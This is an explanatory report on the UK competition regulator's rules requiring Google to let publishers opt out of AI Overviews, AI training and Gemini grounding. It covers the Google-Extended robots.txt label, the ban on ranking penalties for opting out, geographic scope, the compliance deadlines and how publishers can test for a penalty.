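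The supporters included the BBC, DMG Media, the Guardian Media Group, the Professional Publishers Association and several European and American trade bodies. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that sells tools for managing crawlers, supported it too. They told the CMA that better controls within Google's own systems would not be as effective, for several reasons:

- Publishers could see which crawler visited which pages, and so learn more about how Google collected their content for each purpose.
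- They would have more reason to trust that Google was respecting their choices.
- Other companies could build tools and marketplaces around the AI crawler, for example to license content.

The Association of Online Publishers pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI already ran separate crawlers, which suggested that Google could feasibly do the same. But Microsoft and the technology trade group Chamber of Progress told the CMA that requiring this of Google would be disproportionate. Google called it an extreme structural remedy that would disrupt Search without any tangible benefit to consumers.

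The CMA concluded that separate crawlers and better controls would be about equally effective. It accepted that separate crawlers would give publishers extra data, but did not think they needed it to make an informed choice. It also rejected the argument about trust, because separate crawlers would show publishers what Google had collected for AI but not what Google did with a page afterwards. The CMA would still have to check that content from the search crawler did not end up in AI answers.

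If a site admitted only Google's search crawler, its pages would still enter the index that AI Overviews share with ordinary search, and Google would have to stop its AI features from using them. Google could build a second index for AI, or it could mark the pages as off limits, which is much what the Search Console setting already requires. If Google marked the pages, publishers would depend on its internal systems just as they do now. They would at least have some evidence of their own in their server logs, whereas publishers that use the Search Console setting have to watch the AI answers to see whether Google has complied.

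The CMA decided against a second crawler because of its cost. A conduct requirement must be proportionate, so the CMA has to choose the cheaper of two equally effective options. A second crawler covering the whole web would fetch many of the same pages again, so Google would pay for the extra crawling and websites would pay to serve the extra requests. DMG Media and the Guardian Media Group said that the difference to their own servers would be barely noticeable. The CMA answered that even a small cost per site becomes large across all the sites in Google's index.

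Some respondents doubted Google's cost estimates, partly because Google already runs several crawlers. The CMA thought the other crawlers were too small to be a useful comparison. It cited figures from the web-scraping company Thunderbit, which attributed about half of all web crawls in May 2025 to Googlebot, 3.3% to Google's image crawler and 4.3% to its remaining crawlers. Critics also objected that Google had assumed it would need to duplicate much of its other infrastructure. The CMA replied that even if the infrastructure were shared, the expense of crawling twice could alone make separate crawlers the more expensive option.

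The CMA relied partly on Google's own figures, although Google had an interest in making separation look expensive. The regulator used them only as a rough guide to scale, alongside a check of its own. Its conclusion holds as long as a second crawl of the web costs clearly more than adding controls to the existing one. The conclusion is less secure on effectiveness. If the page-level controls prove slow or awkward, the two remedies will no longer look equally good, and publishers will have a stronger case for separate crawlers. Cloudflare and the European Publishers Council, which both argued for separation, accepted that well-designed controls could still help publishers.

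## Keeping content out of model training and the Gemini app

To keep a site's pages out of model training, the owner has to block Google-Extended in the site's robots.txt file, because the Search Console setting does not cover training. Blocking Google-Extended also stops Google from using the pages to ground answers in the Gemini app.

### A sample entry

This entry refuses both uses for a whole site:

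```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

The slash stands for every address on the site. An owner can also block only part of it. In its list of common crawlers, Google gives the example of a site that blocks everything under /archive/ but allows one address inside it, /archive/1Q84. When two rules match the same page, the longer, more specific one applies. Publishers could therefore already refuse training page by page in December 2026, but not yet AI Overviews.

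Google-Extended is a label, not a crawler, even though it goes on a "User-agent" line. Google reads it to decide how it may use the pages that Googlebot and Google's other crawlers fetch under their own names. A site that adds the entry will see the same Googlebot visits in its server logs as before, so the logs cannot show whether Google is respecting the request.

### What Google-Extended covers

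Google introduced the label on 28 September 2023, according to Search Engine Journal. It first applied to Bard, the chatbot now called Gemini, and to Vertex AI, a cloud service for building applications on Google's models. According to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*, the label now covers the training of future Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex AI.

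The Vertex AI part affects products without Google's name. Suppose a hotel chain builds a travel assistant on Vertex AI that looks up information through Google Search. If a travel magazine has blocked Google-Extended, the assistant cannot use the magazine's pages as sources. The magazine's articles can still appear in AI Overviews and AI Mode, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining Google-Extended*.

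### How its reach into Search changed

Google reworded its description of the Google-Extended label on 25 April 2025, after feedback from publishers. According to Search Engine Journal, Google clarified that the label controls training and grounding for Gemini models, not how content appears in Search. But AI Overviews also run on versions of Gemini, which raised the question of whether Google could train those versions on blocked pages.

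A week later, Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, answered that question in court. He was testifying in Washington at a trial over how to restore competition in online search, after a judge ruled the previous year that Google had illegally monopolised the market. Diana Aguilar, a lawyer for the US Justice Department, asked whether Google's search organisation could take a Gemini model and train it on data that publishers had opted out of training. "Correct — for use in search," Collins replied, according to Bloomberg's report, published in Deccan Herald as *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out*.

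The opt-out applied only to DeepMind's work. Other parts of Google could train the models further for their own products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Train Search AI With Web Content After AI Opt-Out* (2025).

Aguilar also produced an internal document from August 2024, which recorded that Google had removed 80 billion of a dataset's 160 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, because publishers had opted out. When Judge Amit Mehta asked whether opt-outs had removed half the data, Collins confirmed it. The figure does not show that the search organisation trained on all of the withheld material, or on any particular part. Collins described what the organisation was able to do, and said he did not know how much additional data it had.

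By July 2026, however, Google's help page for the Search Console setting told owners to use Google-Extended if they wanted to limit training of the models that generate answers in Search's AI features. Google also told the CMA it could ensure that content withheld through the label was not "added back" when it fine-tuned those models. That phrase fits Collins's account that DeepMind filtered out the blocked pages and the search organisation could then use them.

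Google's assurance to the CMA covered only models that it uses exclusively to generate answers in Search's AI features. The binding rule covers the models that generate those answers, with no exception for models that Google also uses for other purposes. This could matter because Google had told the CMA that it also used some of these models for ranking. The CMA redacted parts of Google's evidence on this point, so the published decision does not show how many models Google uses for both.

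### Why the CMA added fine-tuning

The CMA's January 2026 proposal did not cover the fine-tuning of search models, and publishers feared that Google would use fine-tuning as a substitute for grounding. They also wanted control over fine-tuning because their content is valuable for it. A publisher that can refuse this use can also sell permission for it, whether or not fine-tuning takes readers away from its site.

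Google replied that there was "no realistic prospect of harm" to publishers (Tobitt, 2026, *UK publishers urge CMA to curb Google*). It argued that fine-tuning teaches a model how to process information, not what current information to display, and so does not create a substitute for a publisher's website. Besides the risk to ranking, it warned that a control could damage its ability to innovate.

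Google's argument about substitution is strongest for news. A model fine-tuned last month cannot contain this morning's election result, so it has to retrieve a page. The argument is weaker for material that changes slowly. A model trained on thousands of recipes may be able to explain how to make a white sauce without retrieving any of them. Google's reply also does not address the bargaining argument, which does not depend on lost traffic.

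Google had suggested that it could not feasibly keep the model behind its AI answers separate from the one used in the rest of Search. DMG Media and the Guardian Media Group disagreed, arguing that the generative and ranking systems were already separate and could stay that way without a major technical burden.

The CMA sided with the publishers, saying the change would give them confidence that they controlled the full range of AI uses of their content. It expected the extra cost to be modest, since Google-Extended already covered other training and Google could share some of the engineering work with the new controls on grounding. It also did not expect a significant loss of quality, because Google has a very large index and can pay for content it needs.

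Google later told the regulator that it did not expect to need an additional control, which weakened its argument about cost. Site owners therefore use the same robots.txt entry as before, and Google has to apply it to more of its models.

### Whether the change was in place by December 2026

The duty to cover fine-tuning took effect on 3 December 2026. By then Google had been directing site owners to Google-Extended for this purpose for months. On 24 November it published a separate page about the label. Google's *Changelog*, which lists updates to its crawling documentation, says Google added the page to better explain what Google-Extended is, what it covers and how it works. The entry mentions no change in how it works.

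This is good evidence that Google had extended the label's stated purpose before the deadline. It is weaker evidence about what Google's search teams were doing with blocked pages, because outsiders cannot inspect the data used to fine-tune a model or tell from a site owner's robots.txt file whether Google obeys it.

The CMA is better placed to check, because Google must explain in its compliance reports what it has done to make sure the controls work as intended, and the CMA can demand further evidence.

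### Content that a model has already absorbed

The CMA expects Google only to keep withheld content out of later training, so blocking Google-Extended does not remove what a model has already learned.

Even if a newspaper blocked Google-Extended in September 2023, some of its later articles may already be in the models behind AI Overviews if Google's search organisation used its power to train on blocked pages. Google does not have to remove those articles from the models.

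This also makes it risky to lift a block temporarily. Suppose a magazine lifts its block for six months while it negotiates a licence with Google, then restores it when the talks fail. Google must leave the magazine's pages out of later training, but it can keep any model it trained on them during those six months. The magazine would have done better to keep the block until it had signed a deal.

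The control is therefore most useful for work a publisher has not yet released. It may be too late to keep a large archive that Google has crawled for years out of training, but the control can still stop the Gemini app from retrieving those pages.

### Content that Google gets from elsewhere

Paragraph 5(b) of the CMA's notice bans Google from getting around an opt-out, for example by knowingly paying another company to crawl the site. The one exception is for open-source datasets. The CMA considers it reasonable for Google to acquire withheld content through them, provided that the datasets' creators obtained it legally.

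Many publishers objected that this would let Google ignore their choices. If a dataset contains a copy of a newspaper's archive, Google could train on that copy without crawling the newspaper's own site. Publishers pointed out that the legality of some datasets Google has used is contested or unclear. The Guardian Media Group added that publicly available information is not necessarily free to use for every purpose. The European Publishers Council, a trade body, asked for safeguards against open-source datasets and "secondary scraping", which means collecting content from places other than the publisher's own site.

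Several of them wanted the CMA to ban Google from using opted-out content in these datasets. The CMA refused, saying that paragraph 5(b) already dealt with circumvention, that its rule was about content Google collects by crawling the open web, and that open-source datasets are by their nature available to anyone.

That reply makes sense for a competition regulator. The CMA was worried about Google gaining material through its power in search, and a dataset that every rival can download gives Google no such advantage. But the reply does not address the publishers' concern that Google could still train on work they had withheld.

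The legality condition gives publishers some protection, but how much depends on who checks. A dataset may contain material from millions of sites, and the notes do not explain how Google should verify that whoever compiled it obtained everything lawfully. Google must at least tell the CMA in its compliance reports how it has avoided circumventing publishers' choices.

### Why training and the Gemini app share one control

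A site cannot use Google-Extended to refuse training while letting the Gemini app cite its pages. Many respondents to the CMA's consultation, including the BBC, the Financial Times and Trainline, asked for separate controls over training, grounding and fine-tuning. They argued that these uses serve different purposes, so a publisher might reasonably choose differently for each. Some also wanted to negotiate each use separately.

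Google opposed splitting the Google-Extended label. It said a split would not address the CMA's stated concern, which was that publishers were unsure how the label worked, and would not benefit consumers. It also warned that publishers could free-ride by accepting grounding to keep their traffic while refusing the training that makes AI products possible.

Yet a newspaper can already do this in Search by leaving the Search Console setting on "include", so that AI Overviews continue to link to it, and blocking Google-Extended to refuse training. If free-riding were serious enough to justify a single control for Gemini, it would be a problem in Search too.

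The CMA nevertheless left the label unchanged. Its main concern outside Search was that Google could use its position in search to gain an advantage over other AI companies. A publisher can prevent this by refusing both uses together, and the CMA had seen no evidence that it needed to separate them.

A publisher that wants links from the Gemini app has to allow training on its content, which now includes training the models behind AI answers in Search. Choosing "exclude" in Search Console would not prevent that training.

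### A shared training signal planned for 2027

Google plans to support a second way for sites to refuse AI training. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would honour a shared robots.txt instruction, and Anthropic engineer Kevin Kelley said his company had begun building support for it. Kelley wrote the draft specification and submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. A site would put `__usage_ai-training` on the User-agent line instead of the name of a single company's crawler or label. Google intends to start reading the instruction in early 2027, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026).

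The shared instruction will save site owners from keeping a separate entry for each participating company. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google plans to treat the instruction as a block on Google-Extended unless the site's robots.txt file mentions Google-Extended explicitly. Without that mention, a site that uses the instruction to refuse training will also stop the Gemini app from grounding answers on its pages.

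An owner who wants to remain in Gemini's answers can add an entry that allows Google-Extended. But Google-Extended also covers training, so the entry would let Google train on the site while keeping it off limits to the other companies' models. The shared instruction will not remove a site from AI Overviews, so owners will still need the Search Console setting for that.

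## The promise that opting out leaves search ranking untouched

A site that opts out of Google's AI features still depends on Google for its ranking in ordinary search results. Google has promised that opting out will not count against a site in those results, and since 3 December 2026 a binding UK rule has forbidden Google to punish publishers for opting out. Neither guarantees that a site will keep its ranking or the visitors that ranking brings.

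### What Google and the CMA each wrote

When Google announced the Search Console setting on 3 June, it promised not to use the setting as "a ranking signal" for results outside its AI features. A ranking signal is information that Google's systems use to order results, such as the words on a page or the searcher's location. On its help page, Google goes slightly further and describes the setting as not "a ranking or inclusion signal" for other parts of Search. Inclusion means whether a page appears at all, so this wording also rules out using the setting to drop a page from the ordinary results.

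Both statements concern only the inputs to Google's ranking systems. If they are true, the software that orders ordinary results ignores whether an owner has chosen "exclude", but a site's position can still change for other reasons.

In paragraph 9 of the Publisher Conduct Requirement, the CMA forbids Google from trying to stop publishers using the controls and from penalising those who do, "for example by downranking their Search Content, or otherwise disadvantaging them". The disadvantage is measured against content whose publishers have not opted out. The words "otherwise disadvantaging" extend the ban to penalties that don't affect a page's rank, such as making its listing less attractive. The ban applies to every control the rule requires, so it protects a newspaper that blocks Google-Extended to opt out of AI training as well as one that uses the Search Console setting.

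| Text | What it rules out | Binding on Google? | Where | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's announcement | Using the setting as a ranking signal outside the AI features | No | No limit stated | 3 June 2026 |
| Google's help page | Using it as a ranking or inclusion signal in other parts of Search | No | No limit stated | June 2026 |
| Paragraph 9 | Downranking publishers, or otherwise disadvantaging them, for using the controls | Yes | Not limited to results shown in the UK | 3 December 2026 |

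Google can change its own statements at any time, but it must comply with paragraph 9 until at least 10 October 2030, unless the CMA changes or revokes the rule sooner. Sites that opted out in June had to rely on Google's statements alone for more than five months.

The CMA limited most of the rule to what Google shows people in the UK, but it did not limit paragraph 9 in this way. It added the paragraph after the consultation because it recognised that publishers might fear that Google would retaliate against a UK opt-out by demoting them in other countries. The protection is still tied to the controls that the UK rule requires, and the CMA has not explained how it would treat a foreign publisher with hardly any British readers.

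### A ban that depends on purpose

In its interpretative notes, the CMA says that Google should not introduce or keep any ranking signal "whose purpose is to downrank" publishers' content because they opted out. Because this covers existing signals, Google cannot defend a penalty by arguing that it was in place before the rule took effect.

Whether Google keeps the promise depends on its purpose. The CMA accepts that Google may be unable to control for every "second order" effect of the opt-out controls on its ranking algorithm, meaning changes in ranking that result from an opt-out but that Google did not intend.

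Suppose Google began to treat clicks on links in AI answers as evidence of a page's usefulness when ranking ordinary results. There is no sign that it does so. A site that had opted out would receive no such clicks, so it might fall below rivals that did. The publisher would see the same drop whatever Google's reason for using the signal. The drop would probably count as a second-order effect if Google had adopted the signal to find useful pages, but the signal would breach paragraph 9 if Google had adopted it to push publishers back into AI Overviews.

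Google ranks pages by hundreds of factors, and making it liable for every drop after an opt-out would in effect guarantee the positions of sites that opt out, even when a better page appeared. A purpose test avoids this problem, but it leaves publishers to bear any harm that Google did not intend.

The notes apply the same test to how a listing looks. Google should not change how it presents a publisher's results in order to reduce the share of people who click on them. A publisher should therefore not lose features such as snippets for opting out of any of Google's generative AI services.

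Google may still try to persuade publishers to stay, by promoting its AI features or negotiating deals over the controls. It could therefore pay one magazine to remain in AI Overviews and offer nothing to another that has left. This is slightly at odds with the legal basis for paragraph 9, which is a power to stop Google from "requiring or incentivising" publishers to use its AI services alongside its search engine. The CMA seems to accept payment as an incentive, but not treatment in search. Paragraph 9 forbids Google from disadvantaging publishers that leave, so it would rule out a deal that offered better ranking in return for staying.

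### How a site can stay first and lose visitors

The promise and the rule both concern ordinary search results, but a publisher's income depends on visits. A page's rank is its place in the list of ordinary results. Its position on the screen also depends on what Google puts above that list. The number of clicks depends on the page's rank, its position on the screen, and whether searchers have already found their answer.

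In a hypothetical example, a gardening site ranks first for "when to prune roses", a search that 1,000 people make each month. At first, the AI Overview at the top of the page links to the site, and 50 people click that link. Another 150 click the ordinary listing below, for 200 visits in total.

The site then opts out. Google writes the Overview from other gardening pages and links to those instead. The site's ordinary listing still ranks first, and 20 of the 50 people who would have used the AI link now click the listing. The site gets 170 visits, 15% fewer than before.

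Some months later, Google makes its Overviews longer, which pushes the ordinary results off the first screen on most phones. The site still ranks first, but clicks on its listing fall from 170 to 120. It has now lost 40% of its visits from this search in total.

Paragraph 9 would probably not help with either loss. The site lost its link inside the AI feature because it asked to leave, and the paragraph's ban applies only outside those features. The longer Overview pushed down every ordinary listing, including those of sites that had stayed in. Those sites may have a link in the Overview to make up for it, but that link is a benefit of taking part, and Google is free to advertise it. Google would be in breach only if it had lengthened Overviews to punish sites for leaving.

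Opting out can remove more than one link to a site from the same results page. *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (Shepard, 2026) gives the example of a page with three links to Shepard's own site in the AI answer and one in the ordinary results. After an opt-out, only the ordinary link would remain.

Losing AI links can also look like a fall in rank. Some rank-tracking software may record a site's highest link on the page, even if that link is in an AI Overview. If a site was linked in an Overview at the top of the page and was also the first ordinary result, opting out would lower its recorded position even though Google had not moved the ordinary listing. A publisher that suspects a penalty therefore needs to track its ordinary listings separately.

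### Whether refusing training could weaken a site's ranking

Blocking Google-Extended could also lower a publisher's ranking, even if Google does not penalize the publisher for it. When Google opposed a control over fine-tuning, it argued that models not trained on a site's pages would be worse at judging how relevant those pages are. The Search Console setting does not carry this risk.

The argument is plausible in principle. A model learns from its training data which words and ideas belong together. If it had never trained on a site for bell-ringers, whose terms hardly appear anywhere else, it might fail to recognise that one of the site's pages answers a question phrased in everyday language. A recipe site would be at less risk, because the model could learn the same vocabulary from thousands of other sites. Google could still read both sites' pages when ranking them, since the block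 restricts only training and grounding. A model that interprets a page poorly could also overrate it, so the page's rank would not always fall.

The CMA thought Google could manage the risk, but it gave no estimate of how far a site might fall in the search rankings. Google did not publish one either, although it had an interest in stressing the danger.

Google's assurance on fine-tuning covers only the models it uses exclusively for AI answers, which may reduce the risk to ranking. If Google continued to train its shared models on a publisher's content, those models would learn from the pages as before and ranking would not suffer, but the publisher would have less control over training than the binding rule appears to promise. If Google excludes the content from its shared models too, the publisher gets all of that control but also takes on any risk to ranking.

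Any resulting drop in ranking would probably be a second-order effect, so the publisher would have no remedy under paragraph 9. The publisher could remove the block, but Google would have to retrain its models before the publisher's pages would help them.

### How to look for a penalty from outside

The simplest test is to compare a site's search positions before and after it opts out. The owner picks a few hundred searches that matter to the site, records where its ordinary listings appear each day for several weeks, chooses "exclude" and keeps recording. Because Google generally needs a few days to apply the change, the owner should leave out the first week or so after the switch.

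A drop alone would not prove much, because Google constantly changes its ranking systems, competitors publish new pages, and interest in a subject varies by season. If a major ranking update arrived in the same two weeks as the opt-out, the site's owner could not tell which had caused the drop.

A better test is to exclude only part of a site. Suppose a recipe site has similar sections for cakes and soups. Before the test, cake pages appear at position 4.0 on average and soup pages at 4.2. The owner excludes only the cake pages. A month later, the cake pages have slipped to 5.1 and the soup pages to 5.2.

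The cakes fell by 1.1 places, but the soups, which weren't excluded, fell by 1.0. The difference of 0.1 is too small to mean anything in data this noisy. If the soups had stayed at 4.2, the whole drop of 1.1 places would have needed an explanation.

Even then, an update might have affected cake recipes more than soup recipes. The owner could guard against this by pairing up many sections and tossing a coin to decide which of each pair to exclude. Switching the setting back and forth would help too. If the excluded pages fell, recovered when the owner let them back in, and fell again after a second exclusion, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation.

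This design would miss a site-wide penalty. If Google demoted an entire site because its owner had excluded one section, the cake and soup pages would fall together in the rankings, and the difference between them would stay near zero. To find such a penalty, researchers would have to compare many sites that opted out with similar sites that did not. But publishers choose whether to opt out, and those that do may already have been losing search traffic. Their decline would then look like the result of opting out.

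Page-level controls, due in March 2027, should make better experiments possible. A publisher could pick 500 articles at random from a single section and exclude them, so that the excluded and remaining articles would be roughly alike in subject, age and quality.

The tests published by early December 2026 mostly address traffic rather than ranking. Shepard opted out to find out how much traffic the site would lose, and warned other owners that they would probably lose some. Four days after Shepard's article, Southern (2026) reported on one site's opt-out in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, and mentioned a possible increase in clicks on the site's regular listings. The two articles may describe the same experiment, so they should not count as independent results. A ranking penalty would reduce clicks on regular listings, but an increase is only weak evidence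 against one. People who no longer saw the site in the AI answer may have clicked its regular listing instead, as 20 did in the gardening example, and those clicks could hide a small fall in rank.

Counting clicks is also a less reliable way to detect a ranking penalty than measuring rank directly. *Google AI Impressions Moved With No Clear Traffic Change In 10 Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes experiments in which a company changed web pages and measured the results. Most of the changes that altered how often pages appeared in Google's AI features produced no clear change in traffic from unpaid search. The experiments did not involve opting out, but they show that a real effect in Search can be too small to see in visitor numbers.

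No publisher appears to have complained publicly that Google demoted it for opting out. The setting had been available to all websites for only three months, so the lack of complaints is mildly reassuring at most.

### What only Google's records would show

Even a perfect experiment would show only that opting out caused a drop in ranking. Paragraph 9 also requires a purpose, and Google holds the evidence for that. Its code would show whether any ranking system reads the setting. Its design documents and internal messages would show why engineers introduced any signal that hurt sites that had opted out.

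Google could also run a test that nobody outside the company can. It could rank the same pages for the same searches twice, once with its current systems and once with every trace of the opt-out removed, and compare the two lists. Nothing else would differ between the two runs, so competitors' new pages and seasonal changes couldn't explain any difference in ranking.

Several publishers and trade bodies wanted an independent audit at the start, partly to build confidence in Google's compliance. The CMA decided it did not need one. It expects Google to submit a plan setting out Google's internal policies and how the company will monitor and enforce them, followed by regular compliance reports. If the CMA has concerns, it can demand documents, commission a report from an outside expert or open an investigation.

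This is cheaper than an audit, but the CMA will first see the evidence Google has chosen to present. An early audit could also have recorded how Google ranked sites before most of them could opt out, giving investigators a baseline for later results. A well-run outside experiment is therefore still useful to publishers because, although it cannot prove a breach, it could give the CMA a reason to request the records that would.

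### What the fair ranking requirement adds

On 17 June 2026, two weeks after it imposed the publisher rule, the CMA imposed the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement, which bears on the same promise. Google must rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, and must not consider whether a publisher has opted out of its AI features in Search or of any Google service outside Search. Google has until 17 December 2026 to comply, according to the CMA's short guide for publishers, *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026).

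This ban is stricter than paragraph 9 in one respect, because it applies whatever Google's reason for taking the opt-out into account. Suppose Google noticed that sites which opt out tend to have older pages, and used the setting as a rough measure of staleness. Under paragraph 9, it might have a defence that it did not mean to punish anyone. It would still break the fair ranking rule, because it used the setting. The rule may not cover a signal that only happens to affect the same sites, such as the clicks on AI links imagined earlier, since Google would never have looked at the setting itself.

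Google must also ignore whether a publisher advertises with it or has any other commercial arrangement with it. A publisher that accepts payment to stay in AI Overviews should therefore gain no ranking advantage from the deal. Some consultation respondents asked for an explicit ban on considering AI licensing agreements or a publisher's decision to appear in AI features. The CMA replied in its final decision, *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), that the requirement already covered both.

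The fair ranking rule also covers parts of the results page that paragraph 9 does not, including links within AI answers and where Google places ordinary results relative to its AI features. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* confirm that the rule includes web results shown in Top Stories and Discover. Google would have to apply objective criteria, such as relevance and quality, when deciding whether to place an AI Overview above the gardening site's listing. It could still put the Overview first if those criteria supported the choice.

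Top Stories is a harder case when the row of headlines appears inside an AI Overview, where paragraph 9 offers no clear protection. The fair ranking rule also applies inside AI features, so a publisher could argue that Google must not leave it out of the row for opting out. But if the rule is read that literally, it would also stop Google from removing the publisher's links from the rest of the Overview, even though the publisher asked for their removal. The CMA considers the two rules complementary, but it has not said how they apply to a news row inside an AI answer.

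The fair ranking rule has a narrower geographic reach, covering only results shown to people in the UK. If Google demoted a British newspaper in US search results for opting out, the newspaper would have to rely on paragraph 9.

The new duties should make outside testing somewhat easier. Google must give at least 30 business days' notice of ranking changes that publishers can act on, and 15 for other significant changes that it can explain, so a publisher could avoid starting an experiment in the same month as a major update. Google must also publish enough about its ranking criteria and policies for publishers to identify possible discrimination. But to spot a disguised penalty, a publisher would need to know about minor everyday adjustments, which Google does not have to announce, and about individual scoring signals, which it can leave out of its notices of changes.

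A publisher that suspects its ranking fell because it opted out will find the new complaints process of limited use. The CMA designed the process for ranking changes that distort a whole market, and excluded complaints solely about one publisher's position relative to another's. Google must report to the CMA only if at least 50 publishers comment on the same change within 30 business days. Separate brands count as separate publishers even when one company owns them, so a large magazine group might reach 50 on its own, while an independent site could not.

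Publishers can also ask Google to reconsider a manual action, which is a decision by its staff against a particular site, and should normally get a substantive reply within 14 business days. A penalty built into the ranking software would not be a manual action. The owner of a single site would do better to write to the CMA directly or go through a trade association, and the CMA invites both.

The rule also doesn't prescribe a ranking algorithm or an outcome, as the law firm Steptoe notes in its commentary *The Tiger Awakes*. The PPA welcomed the rule but warned that the CMA will mainly judge Google's processes and policies rather than their results. Publishers could still lose much of their visibility under a process that looks compliant on paper, and Google could then argue that it had not intended the harm.

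The PPA's warning applies more strongly to paragraph 9, where intention is part of the test. Judging results alone would create the opposite problem, because some sites must fall in any ranking, and some of those will have opted out. The CMA could reduce the risk, without guaranteeing any site's position, by requiring Google to report regularly how sites that opt out fare in ordinary results compared with similar sites that stay in. Google would have to explain any persistent gap, although the gap would not prove a breach.

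## Where the opt-out applies, the legal deadlines and enforcement

Site owners anywhere can use Google's opt-out setting, and it appears to remove their pages from AI answers in every country. The UK rule that prompted the setting requires Google to honour an opt-out only in answers shown to people in the UK.

### From a UK test to a worldwide setting

In June, Google offered the setting only to some UK site owners. By 9 July, owners in the United States and other countries had begun to find it in their accounts, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* (2026). Many saw it for only some of the sites they managed. In late July, Google still described the release on its help page as limited to some owners.

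Google announced the worldwide release on 31 August. Schwartz (2026) wrote that day in *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* that everyone should "soon" have access, so some accounts may have received the setting slightly later. Since then, owners' access has not depended on their country.

Google's July help page suggests that an excluded site disappears from AI answers in every country, though Google did not say so outright. The page offered no choice of country and set no geographic limit when it said that excluded sites get no traffic or impressions from the AI features. However, the text predates the worldwide release.

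Site owners can use Search Console to check which countries an exclusion covers, because its report on AI features counts impressions by country, as Schwartz notes. For example, if a site normally gets thousands of AI impressions a week in both Britain and France, and both figures fall to zero within a week or so of an exclusion, the exclusion covers France too.

Because the exclusion applies worldwide, a publisher cannot leave AI Overviews in one market and stay in them in another. A London newspaper might want to leave in Britain, where readers already know it, but stay in the United States, where it is looking for new readers. If it keeps its American edition in a separate directory, it can include that directory and exclude the rest of the site. But the setting applies to pages wherever the reader is, so Google could still cite the American pages to somebody in London.

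### Whom the UK rule protects

Paragraph 2 of the CMA's notice limits most of Google's duties to AI output shown to people or organisations "located in the UK". The publisher's location does not matter. In its interpretative notes, the CMA considers it reasonable for Google to rely on the location reported by a searcher's device, so a Leeds resident on holiday in Lyon would normally count as being in France.

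If a French cooking site has opted out, the UK rule obliges Google to keep the site's pages out of the AI answer when someone in Leeds asks how to make a tarte tatin, but not when someone in Lyon does. The same is true of a British site.

| Site that has opted out | Searcher's location | Must Google exclude it under the UK rule? | Does Google's setting appear to exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Leeds | Yes | Yes |
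| French | Lyon | No | Yes |
| British | Leeds | Yes | Yes |
| British | Lyon | No | Yes |

In Lyon, both sites depend on Google's own policy. If Google honoured exclusions only in Britain, it could use their pages in French answers again without breaching this part of the rule. But it could not have limited the setting to British site owners after 3 December, because in Leeds the French site has the same right as the British one. The law therefore required Google to offer the setting in some form to site owners worldwide, but Google chose to apply the exclusions worldwide.

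After its consultation, the CMA clarified that the rule protects all publishers but covers only answers shown in the UK. Its draft had defined a publisher as anyone who makes content available to people in the UK through Google Search. The News Media Association and the Publishers Association, which represents book and journal publishers, asked what this meant for the rule's territorial scope. Google worried that the draft could govern how it used foreign publishers' content in answers to people abroad.

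The CMA included foreign publishers mainly to keep competition between sites fair. If only British sites could opt out, a British cooking site that left AI Overviews might lose readers to a French rival that could not leave. Under the final rule, both have the same choice, as the CMA explains in its decision. A site that opts out may still lose readers to a rival that chooses to stay in.

The regulator also wanted Google to credit sources to the same standard whatever country they come from. It thought a test based on the searcher's location would be practical because Google already monitors where its users are.

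Training is harder to divide by country than grounding. Google can leave a page out of an answer in Leeds and still use it for one in Lyon, but the same trained model may serve both cities. If the French site blocks Google-Extended, Google must keep the site's pages out of future training for models that answer people in the UK. Unless Google builds separate models for the UK, the block would in practice protect the site elsewhere too.

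The ban on penalising publishers for opting out has no such UK limit.

### The timetable

The rule became binding in stages, and Google has reporting deadlines alongside the main ones:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 June 2026 | The CMA imposes the rule |
| Early July 2026 | The CMA expects a written compliance plan and the name of the responsible officer |
| 3 December 2026 | Most duties take effect |
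| 3 January 2027 | First compliance report due |
| 3 March 2027 | Duty to offer page-level control takes effect |
| 3 July 2027 | Second compliance report due; later reports follow yearly |
| 10 October 2030 | The rule expires, unless the CMA ends or extends it |

The Financial Times, the News Media Association and its American counterpart, the News Media Alliance, argued that six months was too long to wait for the main duties because the harm was already well documented and Google could build on existing systems. The CMA kept the six-month period for everything except page-level control. Google therefore honoured opt-outs voluntarily between June and early December.

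The rule expires on the last day of Google's current designation as a firm with strategic market status. If the CMA designates Google again, it can carry the rule over, with or without changes. Until then, the Act requires the CMA to keep reviewing whether to change or revoke the rule.

### How the CMA supervises Google

Google must appoint a nominated officer, who is responsible for monitoring its compliance and making sure it reports properly. The CMA expects the officer to report problems as soon as practicable, without waiting to be asked. In each compliance report, the officer must give an opinion on how far Google has complied and declare that they have taken reasonable steps to check that the report is complete and accurate. Section 84 of the Act, *Compliance reports*, also requires Google to explain how it intends to keep complying.

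The CMA's reporting notice lists what Google must cover. The items most relevant to the opt-out are:

- how Google has checked that each control works, for example through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make it fail;
- how many publishers use each control, and on how many pages or sites;
- which new AI features Google has developed or released, and how the controls apply to them;
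- what compliance concerns outsiders have raised, how Google investigated them and what it concluded.

The last item gives publishers a reason to complain to Google in writing. If a newspaper finds an excluded article in an AI Overview and reports it to Google, Google has to account for the complaint in its next report. The newspaper can also send its evidence directly to the CMA, which can compare it with Google's report.

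The report due on 3 January 2027 covers 3 June to 3 December 2026. The rule was in force for only one day of that period, so the report will mostly describe preparations. It should still include new information about page-level control, because Google must describe the controls it plans to introduce later. The July 2027 report will be the first to cover more than one day of the rule in operation.

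The CMA receives the full versions of both reports in confidence and expects to order Google to publish a summary or an edited version afterwards. It has set no date for publication and will decide each time what the public version must include. Figures on how many publishers have opted out could therefore stay confidential, although they would help other publishers decide whether to do so.

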